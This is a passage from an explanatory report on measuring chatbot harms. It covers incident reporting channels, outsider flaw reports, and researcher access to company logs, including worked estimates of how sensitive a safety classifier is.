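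Several reporting channels can also work better than one. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American regulator, compared with about 6% of drug reactions in the median study of spontaneous reporting. At least ten other channels supplement the main one for reporting wildlife collisions. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because a bird strike is much easier to notice than a side effect.

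Reporting channels also need to be where people already complain. In a European poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. A report button inside a chatbot would therefore probably collect far more cases than a government website. It would also collect many complaints about billing, and the company would hold the results unless a law required it to share them.

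### Reports of flaws by outsiders

A record can include some problems before they cause an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish an incident from a flaw, which is a condition that could lead to an incident. For example, a doctor who finds that a chatbot gives wrong doses when asked in Yoruba has found a flaw, even if no patient has followed the advice.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such reports in 2025. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard form, companies would promise not to take legal action against people who test their products in good faith, and a shared organisation would pass each report to every company it might affect. Software companies already handle security holes in a similar way. Sharing reports matters because several products may be built on the same model and may have the same flaw.

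Flaw reports improve detection, particularly of biased decisions and other harms that no single victim can see. They pose little risk to privacy, because testers can usually show a flaw without using anyone's personal data. However, publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it may help criminals. Like audits, a database of flaws would reflect what testers chose to examine, probably popular products, rather than how many people were hurt.

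To learn how often a flaw causes failures in ordinary use, researchers could follow up with the field testing that Schwartz and colleagues recommend. They could also measure this on a much larger scale from company logs if outsiders could examine them.

### Letting researchers examine company logs

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A chatbot company has to comply only if its service falls into one of these groups. Researchers must also know what to ask for, which is difficult when they cannot see what the company records.

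The most direct form of access would let researchers read a random sample of conversations and check the company's classifier against their own judgement. For rare harms, this would invade the privacy of many people because the sample would have to be large. In the earlier invented example of a chatbot with 10 million users, the classifier missed 700 people with signs of psychosis or mania, about 1 in 14,000 of the users it did not flag. Researchers would have to read the chats of about 43,000 unflagged users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 700.

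A less intrusive option is for researchers to define the harms and for the company to search its logs and return only totals. This would stop the company from choosing which harms to measure, but outsiders would still have to trust its count. They could test the search by adding invented conversations to the logs and checking how many it finds, although real cases may be harder to recognise.

Users can also choose to share their own logs. Hospitals could ask patients whose delusions involved a chatbot for permission to check whether the company's classifier had flagged them. If it had flagged 30 of 50 patients, its sensitivity would be about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The company could use that figure to correct its published estimate. These patients would probably be more severely ill than most people with delusions, and the classifier might do worse on milder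 cases.

Giving researchers access to logs corrects the skew from the disclosure step and, when they use their own definitions, part of the skew from the detection step. Linking logs to medical records would also show what happened after the user stopped typing, but it would intrude much more on privacy. Researchers would still miss harms that never appear in a company's logs, such as most harms to people who don't use its chatbot.
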